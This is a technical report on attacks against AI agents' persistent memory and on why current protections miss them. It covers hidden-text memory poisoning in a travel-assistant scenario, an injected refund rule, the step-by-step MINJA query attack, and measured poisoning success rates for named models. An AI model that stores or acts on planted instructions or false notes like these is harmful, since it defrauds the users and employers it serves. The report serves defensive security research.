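# Security of agent memory, multistep tasks and multiple conversations: what current AI agent protections leave uncovered

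## What an AI agent stores, does and carries between conversations

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results to it. Companies sell agents that write code, answer customers, search the web and arrange travel. Many of these agents keep notes about their users, work through long tasks without supervision and resume earlier tasks in new conversations. But many of the protections around them check only one message, network connection or action at a time. An attacker can plant a false note in March that an agent uses in April, or steer an agent through ten steps that each look harmless but together amount to theft. How well existing protections catch such attacks depends on what an agent stores, who can write to that storage and when the agent uses each stored item again.

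### The loop

A language model takes in text and generates more text. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, describes models as natively stateless, meaning that each run is independent of earlier runs. Continuity comes from the surrounding software, which developers call the harness. It stores text, selects what the model receives and executes the model's requests.

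*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then runs the model on it. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as read a page, send mail or run a command. After a tool call, the harness executes the request, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A task's trajectory is the ordered record of its inputs, tool calls and results.

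Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example of a user who asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The agent uses each result to choose the next step, so nobody can list all the steps beforehand. Text the user never wrote, such as an error message or a web page, therefore influences what the agent does next.

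The context window is the limit on how much text the model can process in one run. Bolin counts it in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and it covers both input and output. Codex resends the accumulated text with every run, so a sentence that enters at step three is normally still in the input at step thirty.

The context window holds the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page in one sequence. Codex attaches roles to the items in its opening prompt, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. A role indicates how much weight a text should carry, but little about who wrote it. Codex gives the same "user" role to the request a person has just typed and to standing instructions it gathers from several other sources. Similarly, project instruction files in Claude Code arrive as a user message, according to Anthropic's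 documentation of its memory.

Two standards govern many of an agent's outside connections. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). It gives agents a common way to reach outside tools such as calendars, mailboxes and databases. On 28 July 2026, the project released a version that has a stateless core and works by separate requests and responses (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A2A (agent-to-agent) covers the messages and tasks that one agent passes to another. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* mentions it as an adjacent standard, less established than MCP.

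### What lasts, and for how long

In this report, a conversation is one continuous run of an agent with its own context window. Many companies and researchers call it a session. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness compacts it by replacing the accumulated text with something shorter. Claude Code replaces it with a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Codex replaces it with a list of items, one of which is encrypted so that people can't read it. Late in a long task, the agent may therefore be working from text that differs from what the user and the tools originally supplied, and a restriction the user typed at the start may be missing.

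The harness can also keep a full transcript outside the window. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's computer, so the user can reopen the conversation or copy its history into a new branch. A fresh conversation does not load that history. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a set period.

Persistent memory is anything the agent system stores in one conversation and can load into a later one. Researchers classify it with terms from psychology. *IFCMemoryBench*, a 2026 test of agents that look up building data, distinguishes semantic memory (facts and preferences), episodic memory (particular past events) and procedural memory (skills and routines). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates these terms with an agent that handles customer returns. Each return leaves an episodic record. After hundreds of returns, the agent may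 condense the pattern into a semantic rule, such as "express replacement is open to customers who received damaged items within seven days". Its procedural memory is a stored script for processing a return. According to the paper, the condensing step is fragile and hard to validate. This affects security as well as accuracy, because a false record can survive as part of a general rule after its link to the original event is lost.

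ChatGPT's persistent memory has come to depend less on users asking it to remember things. When the feature first appeared in April 2024, it wrote entries during a conversation and relied on strong cues, typically a request to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without such a request, and in 2026 it built a new memory system on that process, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region, so memory may draw on emails from anyone who has the user's address.

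Users can view and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may not include every detail. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory that came from it, so the user has to delete both.

Claude Code stores its notes more visibly, in plain text files that the user can open and edit. The agent writes the notes itself, based on the user's corrections and preferences and on facts about the project. At the start of every conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and it opens the longer notes that the index lists when it needs them. The deletion of old transcripts doesn't affect these files, so a note can remain after the only full record of the conversation that produced it is gone.

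Larger stores need a way to choose which entries to load. One common design is a vector store, in which software converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts each new question in the same way and fetches the entries whose numbers are closest. Liang and colleagues describe some systems that retrieve entries by this similarity alone and others that weigh several factors. With either method, an entry about emergency travel bookings can go unused for weeks until someone asks about a cancelled flight.

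Instruction files are the remaining kind of storage. People write most of them, to avoid repeating the same guidance. Claude Code loads the main files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in full at the start of a conversation, and loads others when the agent works in the folders that contain them. Stored procedures, which Anthropic calls skills, load as a short description at the start and in full once the agent uses them. Some research systems also store executable code under a description of what it does, so that the agent can run it again in later tasks.

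Teams share project instruction files through their code repository, so a colleague's edit can reach everyone's agent. Anthropic evidently regards this as a risk, since Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's instruction file pulls in a file from outside the working folder. Anthropic also cautions that the agent reads these files as context and is not forced to follow them. An instruction not to delete records makes deletion less likely, but preventing it takes a separate program that blocks the tool call.

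### Whose instructions count

A principal is a person, organisation or agent on whose behalf someone gives an instruction or takes an action. An employee who uses a company's travel assistant is one principal, and her employer, whose travel policy the assistant should follow, is another. Delegation means passing limited authority from one principal to another. For example, the employee might let the assistant read her calendar and spend up to a certain sum, and the assistant might hand the hotel search to a second agent. In Claude Code, such a subagent works in its own context window and returns a summary to the main agent, so what the subagent read stays out of the main agent's context.

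When the assistant opens a web page, the page's text enters the same context window as the employee's request, even though the page's owner is not a principal and has no authority over the task. The model cannot reliably tell which sentences it should obey. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

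Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into persistent memory so that it affects later behaviour. Prompt injection is one way to do it. Microsoft (2026) describes a one-click version in which the attacker distributes a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. As soon as the user follows the link, the assistant processes the prompt's instructions about its memory. A false statement of fact can also poison memory, even without an instruction, if the agent later relies on it.

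### A travel assistant and a false booking provider

The difference is clear in a scenario from *Beyond Prompt Injection*, which Faizan wrote for Forcepoint, a company that sells security products for AI agents. A business gives its staff a travel assistant that can browse the web and remembers preferences and booking instructions between conversations. An attacker publishes a page of travel advice designed to rank well in searches. Near the bottom, in text hidden from human visitors, the attacker names ABC Travel Support as the official provider for emergency bookings and asks the assistant to remember that.

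The assistant opens the page during an ordinary task. A separate program first strips out the formatting and passes on all the readable text, including text that a browser would not display. The assistant stores the claim about ABC Travel Support as a useful fact. A month later, an employee writes that her flight has been cancelled and asks what to do. The assistant retrieves the entry and recommends the attacker's company.

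The example is hypothetical. Faizan calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario", and the short program that accompanies it contains no language model. The program uses fixed text patterns to pick out the false claim, saves it to a file and pastes it into a reply when certain keywords match. This shows the order of events but not how often a real assistant would behave this way. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that experiments on working models have reported high success rates under favourable conditions. The attack succeeds only if the agent finds the page, keeps the claim and retrieves it for the right question, and the employee then takes the advice.

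By the same token, a defender can break the chain at four places.

1. Reading. The program that extracts text from the page could discard whatever a browser would not display. This would stop the scenario as Faizan wrote it, but an attacker could print the same claim in plain view, where a hurried reader might take it for an ordinary recommendation. The harness could also label all text from unfamiliar sites as untrusted, which helps only if later steps respect the label.

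2. Storing. Here a stranger's claim becomes part of the agent's own notes. The harness could ask the user to confirm the entry, or hold it back on the strength of a risk score, as Faizan proposes. It could also store the entry's provenance, meaning a record of where the content came from and what it was derived from. Systems that write memories in the background have no natural moment at which the user would be asked.

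3. Recalling. By the time the employee asks for help, the attacker's page is nowhere in the context, and her question is entirely innocent. A filter that examines only her message has no reason to object. The harness could compare the retrieved entry with the company's travel policy, or refuse entries that no user has confirmed, but if the store kept the bare sentence without its provenance, the entry looks the same as one the employee supplied herself.

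4. Acting. In Forcepoint's version the harm arrives as advice. The recommendation itself involves no tool call, so a check that examines only tool calls would have nothing to inspect. If the employee had also delegated the power to book and pay, the assistant would have to request a payment, and the harness could stop to ask her whether she really wants to send money to a company her employer has never used.

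## What current protections check and where coverage is thin

Suppose the employee in the travel scenario has let her assistant book and pay for trips. Relying on the false note, the assistant requests a payment of $400 to ABC Travel Support. Her employer may have half a dozen protections in place before the money is sent, but most would let the request through because it is well formed, comes from the company's real assistant and goes to the company it names. The false note came from a web page a month earlier, and hardly any of the protections have access to that history.

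### What each control examines

Encrypted connections stop outsiders from reading or altering the traffic between two programs. On a mutually authenticated connection, each program also presents a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to a name. The software at each end checks the certificate and the integrity of the data, then accepts or drops the connection. It doesn't examine what the data means, and it keeps no record of the content once the connection closes. The $400 would travel safely to the real owner of ABC's certificate. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes a similar point about signed messages between agents. A signature exposes an impostor, but an agent that an attacker has taken over can still sign properly.

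An access token is a string that a service accepts as proof of permission. The service checks the token's issuer, expiry date and scope, and decides whether the request falls within that scope. For example, a valid token for payments of up to $1,000 permits any payment within that limit. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, note that this decision leaves out the sensitivity of the data, the purpose of the request, the history of earlier interactions and the people who will eventually receive the information. A separate problem is establishing whose identity the token proves.

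An outbound allowlist names the network addresses that an agent may contact. The software that enforces it checks little besides the destination of each connection. Here it would help unless someone had put ABC on the list. It would not help if the attacker took payment through a large booking site that the employer had approved, or if the assistant only recommended ABC and the employee phoned the company herself. Tran and colleagues write that such a rule can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination, but not from oversharing with an approved one.

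A gateway is a program through which an organisation routes its agents' requests, and a sidecar is a small gateway that runs beside a single agent. Either can read a request's destination, tool name and arguments, and then pass, alter or block the request. Simple rules check each request separately. A rate limit also counts recent requests, but a count of payments doesn't show why the agent chose a particular payee.

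A sandbox confines a program to certain files, commands and network addresses. It checks each attempted operation against fixed rules, and this can work well. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) reports that agents stayed within their permitted folders when the software worked out each file's true location before checking it, or ran the agent in isolation. But an assistant that keeps notes needs somewhere to write them, so the sandbox allows the false note. According to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of how developers build agents, such mechanisms constrain actions and flows of information but cannot establish that an authorised decision is correct.

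A content filter checks a message, a document or a tool's result for problems such as injected instructions or personal data. Some filters use fixed patterns and others use a trained classifier. The filter passes, blocks or edits each item without considering earlier ones. In the travel scenario, it has the best chance of catching the attack when the assistant opens the attacker's page, but a sentence naming an official booking provider looks much like the true statements on other travel sites.

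### Why the same message gets the same verdict

In their basic form, these checks are all stateless, meaning that each verdict depends only on the message, connection or call being checked. A stateful check also considers recorded earlier events. Even a well-built stateless check is limited because it cannot consider those events.

A stateless check bases its verdict only on the current payment request, so identical requests get the same verdict. A request to pay ABC could have either of two histories. In history A, the employee picked ABC herself after comparing prices. In history B, the assistant took the name from the false note. If the two payment requests are identical, the check must either block a legitimate payment in A or allow the fraud in B.

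Randomizing the check's decision doesn't help. If the check blocks *m* with probability *q*, it raises a false alarm in A with probability *q* and misses the fraud in B with probability 1 − *q*, so the two rates always add up to 1. If a share *p* of all such requests is fraudulent, the overall error rate is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. This is linear in *q*, so its minimum is at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1 and equals the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. When one request in a hundred is fraudulent, the check makes the fewest errors by allowing every request, including all the fraudulent ones.

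The argument applies only to messages that are harmless after one history and harmful after another. A request to send the company's password file to a stranger is harmful after any history, so a stateless check can catch it. The argument also depends on how much text counts as the message. A filter placed where Codex resends its accumulated text receives most of the conversation's history with each input, but not other conversations or details lost in compaction.

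The defender can get around the limit either by keeping a record and consulting it or by attaching the history to the message, for example with a label showing that the payee's name came from an unfamiliar website. The label makes the requests in A and B different. The version of MCP released in July 2026 handles requests separately, so someone has to build the record or the label into the software around it.

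The same proof works with whole conversations in place of messages. A monitor may follow every step of a task but discard its records when the conversation ends, which makes it stateless between conversations. If the April conversation is identical in a clean case and a poisoned one, that monitor gives the same verdict on both. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* describes ShieldAgent, a tool that checks an agent's trajectory against rules taken from policy documents. Such a tool can catch a bad sequence of steps, but its ability to catch one that began last month depends on how long the operator keeps the trajectory and whether the tool checks it again.

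### The case for enforcement in the network

Tran and colleagues argue for putting more protection into the network, because a check there doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. Prompt instructions and extra training in caution rely on the model to enforce the rules on itself, so an attacker who can steer the model through prompt injection can also steer it past those rules. A separate program that handles the agent's traffic applies the rules even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

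Tran and colleagues take as their model Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks in which a central controller set the policy and simple switches enforced it. The design worked only if all traffic passed through the switches. They also answer the end-to-end argument, an old principle of internet design which holds that a function belongs at the endpoints if only the endpoints can carry it out completely. They reason that an agent cannot reliably block its own leaks if an attacker can manipulate it, so the argument for putting that function at the endpoint does not apply.

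In their proposed system, an agent starts with no permission to send anything. For each task, a trusted authority grants it narrow permissions that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose. The agent's requests then go through a sidecar, in these steps:

1. The sidecar intercepts the action before it takes effect. The list of actions includes tool calls, file access, messages to other agents and operations on memory.
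2. A classifier sorts the action by type, sensitivity and risk.
3. Clear cases go to a component that applies fixed rules. Cases that depend on context go to a second component, which gathers the user's intent, the state of the task and the agent's recent interactions.
4. The sidecar allows, edits or denies the action, or asks a person to approve it, and records the decision.

The component that weighs context draws on privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's idea that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms on which people share it. For example, it may be appropriate to send a patient's details to a health application but not to a restaurant's booking service, even if the network permits both connections.

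This design is stateful, at least for recent interactions, so the proof about stateless checks doesn't rule out its success. It might detect that no employee had ever approved ABC. But Tran and colleagues don't specify how much history the system should keep, and they report no test results for their reference design. They also concede that an attacker could mislead the sidecar by manipulating the context the agent supplies. The sidecar inspects only what leaves the agent. They write that inspecting what comes in would be much harder because a malicious sender can avoid any channel the sidecar can read. The attacker's travel page would therefore still reach the assistant. And if an agent keeps its notes in local files, as Claude Code does, the sidecar has to intercept file operations on the user's computer, which is more than a network device normally does.

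### A map of attacks and defences

Tran and colleagues make their proposal because they think the network is underused. They write that today's privacy defences for multi-agent systems sit "almost entirely at the application and endpoint layer", which contradicts the common impression that most agent protections sit in communications and networks. Chu has produced the most detailed map for testing that impression. It covers 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026, screened from 1,634 search results.

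Chu sorts these papers by the part of the system they concern and by the delay between planting an attack and its effect. The seven parts, or layers, are foundation (the trained model), reasoning (the model's plans), memory, tool use, coordination (messages between agents), ecosystem (outside components such as MCP servers and software packages) and governance (logs and accountability). The four classes of delay are within one run of the model, within one conversation, in a later conversation, and with no link to conversations. The last class contains gradual drift in an agent's behaviour and hidden triggers trained into the model. A paper can fit several cells, so the 116 papers produce 144 assignments. In the table, "none" marks the cells for which Chu lists no defence.

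| Layer | Same run | Same conversation | Later conversation | Drift or hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 13 | 9 (none) | 4 (none) | 6 (none) |
| Reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool use | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 (none) |
| Coordination | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 (none) |
| Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1 (none) | 0 (none) |
| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The two fast columns hold 105 of the 144 assignments, or 73 percent. Chu focuses most on the bottom right corner, where the three upper layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) meet the two slow columns. Those six cells hold 9 assignments, or 6.3 percent. But the upper layers get few papers in any column, and the slow columns get few in any row. If the two tendencies were unrelated, the corner would hold about 10 assignments based on the row and column totals, so it is not unusually empty. Chu also places the most severe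 threats in that corner, but the coding rules include no score for severity.

Chu's map of published defences shows more work on memory than one might expect, and much less on attacks that unfold slowly elsewhere in the system. Of its 15 classes of defence, three are claimed to cover memory attacks that take effect in a later conversation: access control, agreement between several sources before an entry is stored, and fixed rules about how memory may change. Only immediate attacks on tool use have more, with four. Delayed attacks on tool use have only one, which is to ask a person for approval.

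### How far to trust the map

The defence counts record the coverage claimed for each class. Chu calls them an upper bound and warns that nobody has properly tested the claims about slow attacks. One class, tools that inspect a model's inner workings, has claimed coverage in all four columns, but Chu says that in practice it covers little beyond the first.

One person assigned the papers to cells, and nobody independently checked the coding. The rule for doubtful cases was to choose the lower layer and the faster class, which tends to empty the same corner that the survey reports as empty. Chu also included 26 recent papers because they addressed sparsely filled cells, which has the opposite effect. The 6.3 percent figure stayed below 9 percent when Chu tested it by dropping papers and reassigning cells at random. Chu acknowledges that these tests cannot detect a consistent bias in the coding.

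Some of the counts are also inconsistent. Chu says that three of the seven undefended cells contain documented attacks, yet six of the seven hold papers. One omitted cell, the foundation layer with hidden triggers, holds six papers by Chu's count, and Chu describes several of them as attacks. Elsewhere the survey names only four undefended cells, gives the number of defence papers as both 18 and 15, and gives the count for the corner as both 9 and 8. These discrepancies don't overturn the broad pattern, but they make the individual cells less reliable.

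The number of defence papers matters more, because an empty cell in Chu's map means that none of the 15 or 18 defence papers covered it. A larger sample might fill some of the gaps. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), which reviewed work up to October 2025, found 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods in 128 papers. Two discrepancies suggest that Chu's second-hand figures need checking. Chu gives the size of that survey as about 140 papers. More seriously, Chu credits a finding about lost audit evidence to a benchmark, but the reference leads to *Agent Audit* (2026), which describes a program that looks for security risks in an agent's code and configuration files.

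### Can a defence at one layer catch an attack at another?

Chu supports the map with a proposition, called defence non-transferability, that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack at another. Chu assumes that the defence is pure, meaning that its alarm depends only on what it observes at its own layer, and that the attack is localised, meaning that it changes nothing outside the layer it targets. Under these assumptions, an attack on another layer doesn't change the probabilities of what the defence observes, so the alarm goes off exactly as often as it would without the attack.

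The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. A check cannot detect an attack if it observes none of the attack's effects, so the proof's practical importance depends on how many attacks leave no trace at other layers. Chu defends the purity assumption by saying that most deployed defences read one kind of input, but gives no count. The localisation assumption is harder to accept, because the source of a false memory may leave a trace at another layer.

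In Chu's own example, a customer sends a support agent a receipt containing an instruction, in tiny text, to remember a rule for approving one person's refunds without verification. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves the rule in a different conversation and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. According to Chu, no single conversation contains evidence of the attack. But the first conversation contains the instruction twice, in the text of the receipt and in the note to be saved to memory. A filter on tool results could check the first copy, and a filter on memory writes could check the second. Either filter might still fail to recognise the text as malicious, and a plain false statement, like the one about ABC, would be harder to spot than an instruction.

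An appendix to the survey excludes from the proposition attacks that span several layers and defences that read more than one layer. Chu describes dangerous attacks as frequently spanning several layers, so the proposition leaves out many of the cases that matter. It still applies to a check that reads only the employee's April message, so a defender does better to add a check where outside text enters memory.

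### Is the coverage mostly in communications and networks?

Other surveys don't support that description either, at least for published research. In *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, Xu and Chen (2026) sorted 19 studies into four layers. Thirteen concerned either the text that reaches the model or the use of tools, two concerned stored state, and two concerned the surrounding ecosystem. Only two of the 19 proposed a full defence, and another two offered a partial one. Xu and Chen chose this small sample as representative, so the proportions are rough. They did find controls designed for memory, including checks before writing, records of where an entry came from, isolation between conversations and the gradual removal of old entries.

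*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers on attacks, defences and the use of agents in security work. Most of the defences target injection attacks, and poisoning gets less attention. Most also act before the model processes its input, while only a minority monitor what happens afterwards. This finding concerns when defences act more than where they are placed, because input can be screened anywhere from the network to the agent's own code.

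*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 sources, comes closest to assessing whether the protections work. It lists 660 pairs in which a source links a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed 278 of these pairs (42 percent), and only 32 showed strong coverage, which is 12 percent of the assessed pairs and about 5 percent of all pairs. Safeguards in the unassessed pairs may still work. The review finds significant gaps in protection against attacks that are delayed, combine several harmless-looking parts, depend on meaning, or happen after the attacker has already got in.

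The surveys agree that research concentrates on prompts, injected text and tools. Several also find thin coverage of delayed and multi-part attacks, even though defences for memory exist. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because the surveys sort papers differently and probably include some of the same ones. On this evidence, published defences are weak against attacks that unfold over time, and "mostly communications and network" describes those defences poorly.

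Deployed products could differ from what these surveys suggest, because the surveys count publications, and a company that encrypts its agents' traffic and issues them with tokens has no reason to write a paper about it. Chu's search left out most conference talks by security practitioners, suppliers' advisories and reports by testing teams, and Chu cautions that the 18 defence papers are not an inventory of what industry has installed. The claim about networks may therefore hold for ordinary corporate deployments, but establishing it would require a count of products or installations.

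### What agent frameworks check by default

Audits of agent frameworks, the libraries of ready-made parts from which developers build agents, get closer to deployed software. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. The audit checked whether fixed code inspects the actual values in a model's tool call before the call takes effect, and blocks the call if it can't establish that those values are permitted.

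The three frameworks limit which tools the model can use or what a key gives access to, but none of them checks whether a particular payment may go to a particular recipient. An attacker can exploit that gap by turning the agent into a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The travel assistant is one when it pays ABC with the employer's money. The audit covered code and documentation and did not involve attacks on live services. It describes the missing check as a design choice that leaves the job to the developer who assembles the agent, so a careful developer may well have added one.

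*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reached a similar result for a partly different group of four frameworks, including CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP. Three met none of the paper's eight requirements for identity and authorisation by default, and MCP met some. A sample agent built for the paper passed one broad credential to every subagent and let the model decide what was allowed. All four simulated attacks on it succeeded, but this was almost certain because it had none of the eight protections, so the inspection of real frameworks is more informative.

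*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* tested LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, and describes better settings that restrict tools, fix the order of steps and require approval. In one test, a configured approval step prevented unauthorised changes to the computer the agent ran on. Still, a check on values alone would be stateless. It could refuse any payee the employer hasn't approved, but if the payee was approved, it couldn't detect whether the employee or a web page had supplied it.

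For long tasks, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that developers should store authorisation as a lasting record outside the prompt, so that nobody has to infer it from the transcript. A spending limit the employee typed at the start would then remain on record even if compaction removed her sentence from the model's input.

The code that connects an agent's components also needs checking. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that developers usually secure an agent one component at a time: the model refuses dangerous requests, someone has vetted the skills, and the sandbox confines the commands. The connecting code interprets the model's reply, selects the tool and writes the result into memory. If it runs a skill's setup routine before checking permissions, the user isn't protected, even if the skill is harmless and the permission check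 is correct.

### Why the gap exists

The best-documented reason for this gap is how researchers test agents. All ten security benchmarks in Chu's comparison cover only one conversation, although benchmarks that cover several have appeared since. Xu and Chen find that many studies use fairly short tasks and rarely examine attacks that activate later or recovery from an attack. A test with only one conversation can't measure the benefit of a defence that compares conversations, which presumably discourages people from building one.

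Across the defences that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, stronger protection consistently took more time and tokens. Xu and Chen describe how strict isolation between conversations, or rapid removal of old entries, can also take away the context that made the agent useful. For example, erasing a travel assistant's memory every night would stop it from acting on last month's false note, but would also make it forget that the employee needs a wheelchair-accessible room.

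Other explanations are plausible, but so far they are inferences. Companies had firewalls, token services and gateways before they had agents, and may have carried them over. Tran and colleagues describe traditional security as built on fixed rules and permissions, but they don't study why companies chose particular tools for their agents. Convenience may also matter, because a network connection is an easy place to intercept traffic and the proposed sidecar needs no changes to the agent's code. There is no equally convenient place to compare events far apart in time, such as a web page from March and a payment in April.

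That comparison would require keeping prompts, documents and tool results for weeks or months. The records would take up storage and contain whatever employees and customers had told the agent, which would make them worth stealing. Chu reports that current frameworks don't maintain the baselines needed to monitor behaviour across conversations. The reason could be privacy, expense or lack of demand, and finding out would take evidence from the companies that build and run these systems.

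## How a planted memory is written, recalled and acted on

The harm a false note like the one about ABC Travel Support can do depends on how often agents save, retrieve and use such notes. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on six recent models and measured each stage separately. They call the method sleeper memory poisoning because the planted memory lies dormant until a later conversation touches on its subject.

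### Three stages and their product

An attack succeeds only if the agent writes the attacker's content to persistent memory, recalls it in a later conversation and acts on it. The overall probability is therefore a product:

*P*(success) = *P*(written) × *P*(recalled, given written) × *P*(acted on, given recalled)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so the stages don't have to be independent. But a tester must measure the recall rate only over memories that the agent wrote, and the action rate only over memories that it recalled.

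In the tests where the attacker wanted the agent to take some action, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the planted memory 6.5 percent of the time. When a later request was on a related subject, the memory system recalled the entry 94 percent of the time, and Sonnet acted on it in 60 percent of those cases. Multiplying the three rates (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60) gives a combined rate of about 3.7 percent. Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates from 3.0 to 66.0 percent across the six models. The lowest is almost certainly Sonnet's, because every other model's product is above 50 percent. The gap between 3.7 and 3.0 is small compared with the uncertainty, since the writing rate comes from 200 cases and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 10 percent.

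The match is worse for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its three rates were 97, 98 and 83 percent, which multiply to an estimated combined rate of 79 percent, but no model's reported combined rate exceeds 66 percent. A likely reason is that Pulipaka and colleagues tested recall and action on the same sample of planted memories for every model, whether or not that model would have written them. They did this because Sonnet had written too few to test. The reported combined rates may also come from a different memory set-up.

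The breakdown also shows that Sonnet was cautious about what it saved to memory but much less cautious about what it later found there. If it had written planted memories as readily as GPT-5.4, the product of its rates would have been 55 percent.

### Getting the memory written

Some early studies gave the attacker direct access to the memory store. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, cite AgentPoison, a 2024 attack of that kind, and object that real attackers often lack such access. Their own attack, MINJA, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, needs only ordinary queries. It targets agents that save past questions together with their reasoning and reuse similar ones as worked examples. In a medical-records agent, it proceeds as follows:

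1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about one patient and adds a false claim that leads the agent to look up a different patient.
2. The agent answers, and the attacker gives feedback that leads it to store the question with its reasoning.
3. The attacker repeats the question with less and less of the added claim, until the stored question looks like one any clinician might ask.
4. A clinician later asks about the first patient. The agent retrieves the stored examples, copies their reasoning and returns the wrong patient's data.

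Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, they got malicious records into memory in 98.2 percent of attempts and produced the intended reasoning in 76.8 percent. The attack assumes that all users share one memory, so a personal assistant that serves a single user is exposed to it only if the attacker takes over the account. Dong and colleagues consider such a takeover more feasible than gaining a developer's access.

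The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* controls only something the user shows to the assistant, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 test cases, each pairing a document with an attacker's goal. In 500, the goal was to change the assistant's behaviour, for instance by giving it a false belief about the user's preferences. In the other 200, it was to make the agent take an action. They used one language model to propose attack texts and another to criticise those that failed, until they had a text that worked across many documents and goals.

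With that text, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the planted memories about behaviour and 91.5 percent of those about actions. Sonnet saved 64.2 and 6.5 percent, respectively. The attacker's effort made a large difference for some models. With a simpler attack, a fake user review at the end of a document, GPT-5.5 saved memories about behaviour only 4.2 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro saved them 79 percent of the time.

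How often an agent writes planted memories depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with the document layout and memory tools of Claude or Gemini, it wrote planted memories less often. Rates also fell for all six models when a separate program observed the conversation and then decided what to save. For goals about actions, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 97.0 to 61.5 percent. But such a program may work in the background after the agent has read the document, so the write can't be stopped during the conversation.

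Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of the attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the method also works on real products but is weak evidence of how often it would work there.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four routes by which outside text becomes a memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing rule to save whatever seems useful. The harness may carry the text into memory when it compacts a long conversation. The agent may also turn a finished task into a stored procedure, including any step the attacker inserted. A related attack plants a fake record of an earlier success for the agent to imitate. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes the resulting change in behaviour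 as durable and needing no special phrase to trigger it.

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, two autonomous assistants with persistent memory. The attacker again controlled only outside content. On average, OpenClaw saved the attacker's content in 34.25 percent of cases and Hermes in 66.67 percent. The gap was widest for plain false statements like the one about ABC, which OpenClaw saved in 8.33 percent of cases and Hermes in 64.50 percent. Both assistants used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software. Hermes has a broader rule about what to keep, and it compacts its memory once it reaches only 2,200 characters. When the attacker repeated a claim across several inputs, Hermes saved it in 85.17 percent of cases, because the summariser that compacts the memory gives repeated claims more weight.

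*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared three channels through which an attacker could plant text: a user's message, a tool's result and a message from another agent. It ran 1,227 cases on ten models, and each model answered a later question designed to draw on the planted memory. The share of answers that matched the attacker's target ranged from 54.67 percent for GPT-4o to 66.87 percent for GPT-5. Without the planted text, the models answered correctly at least 91 percent of the time, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the result. Tool results and messages from other agents corrupted more answers than user messages did. Because the study measured only the whole process, from planted text to final answer, its figures can't be used to determine whether the channel matters more when the memory is written or when the model later decides whether to trust it.

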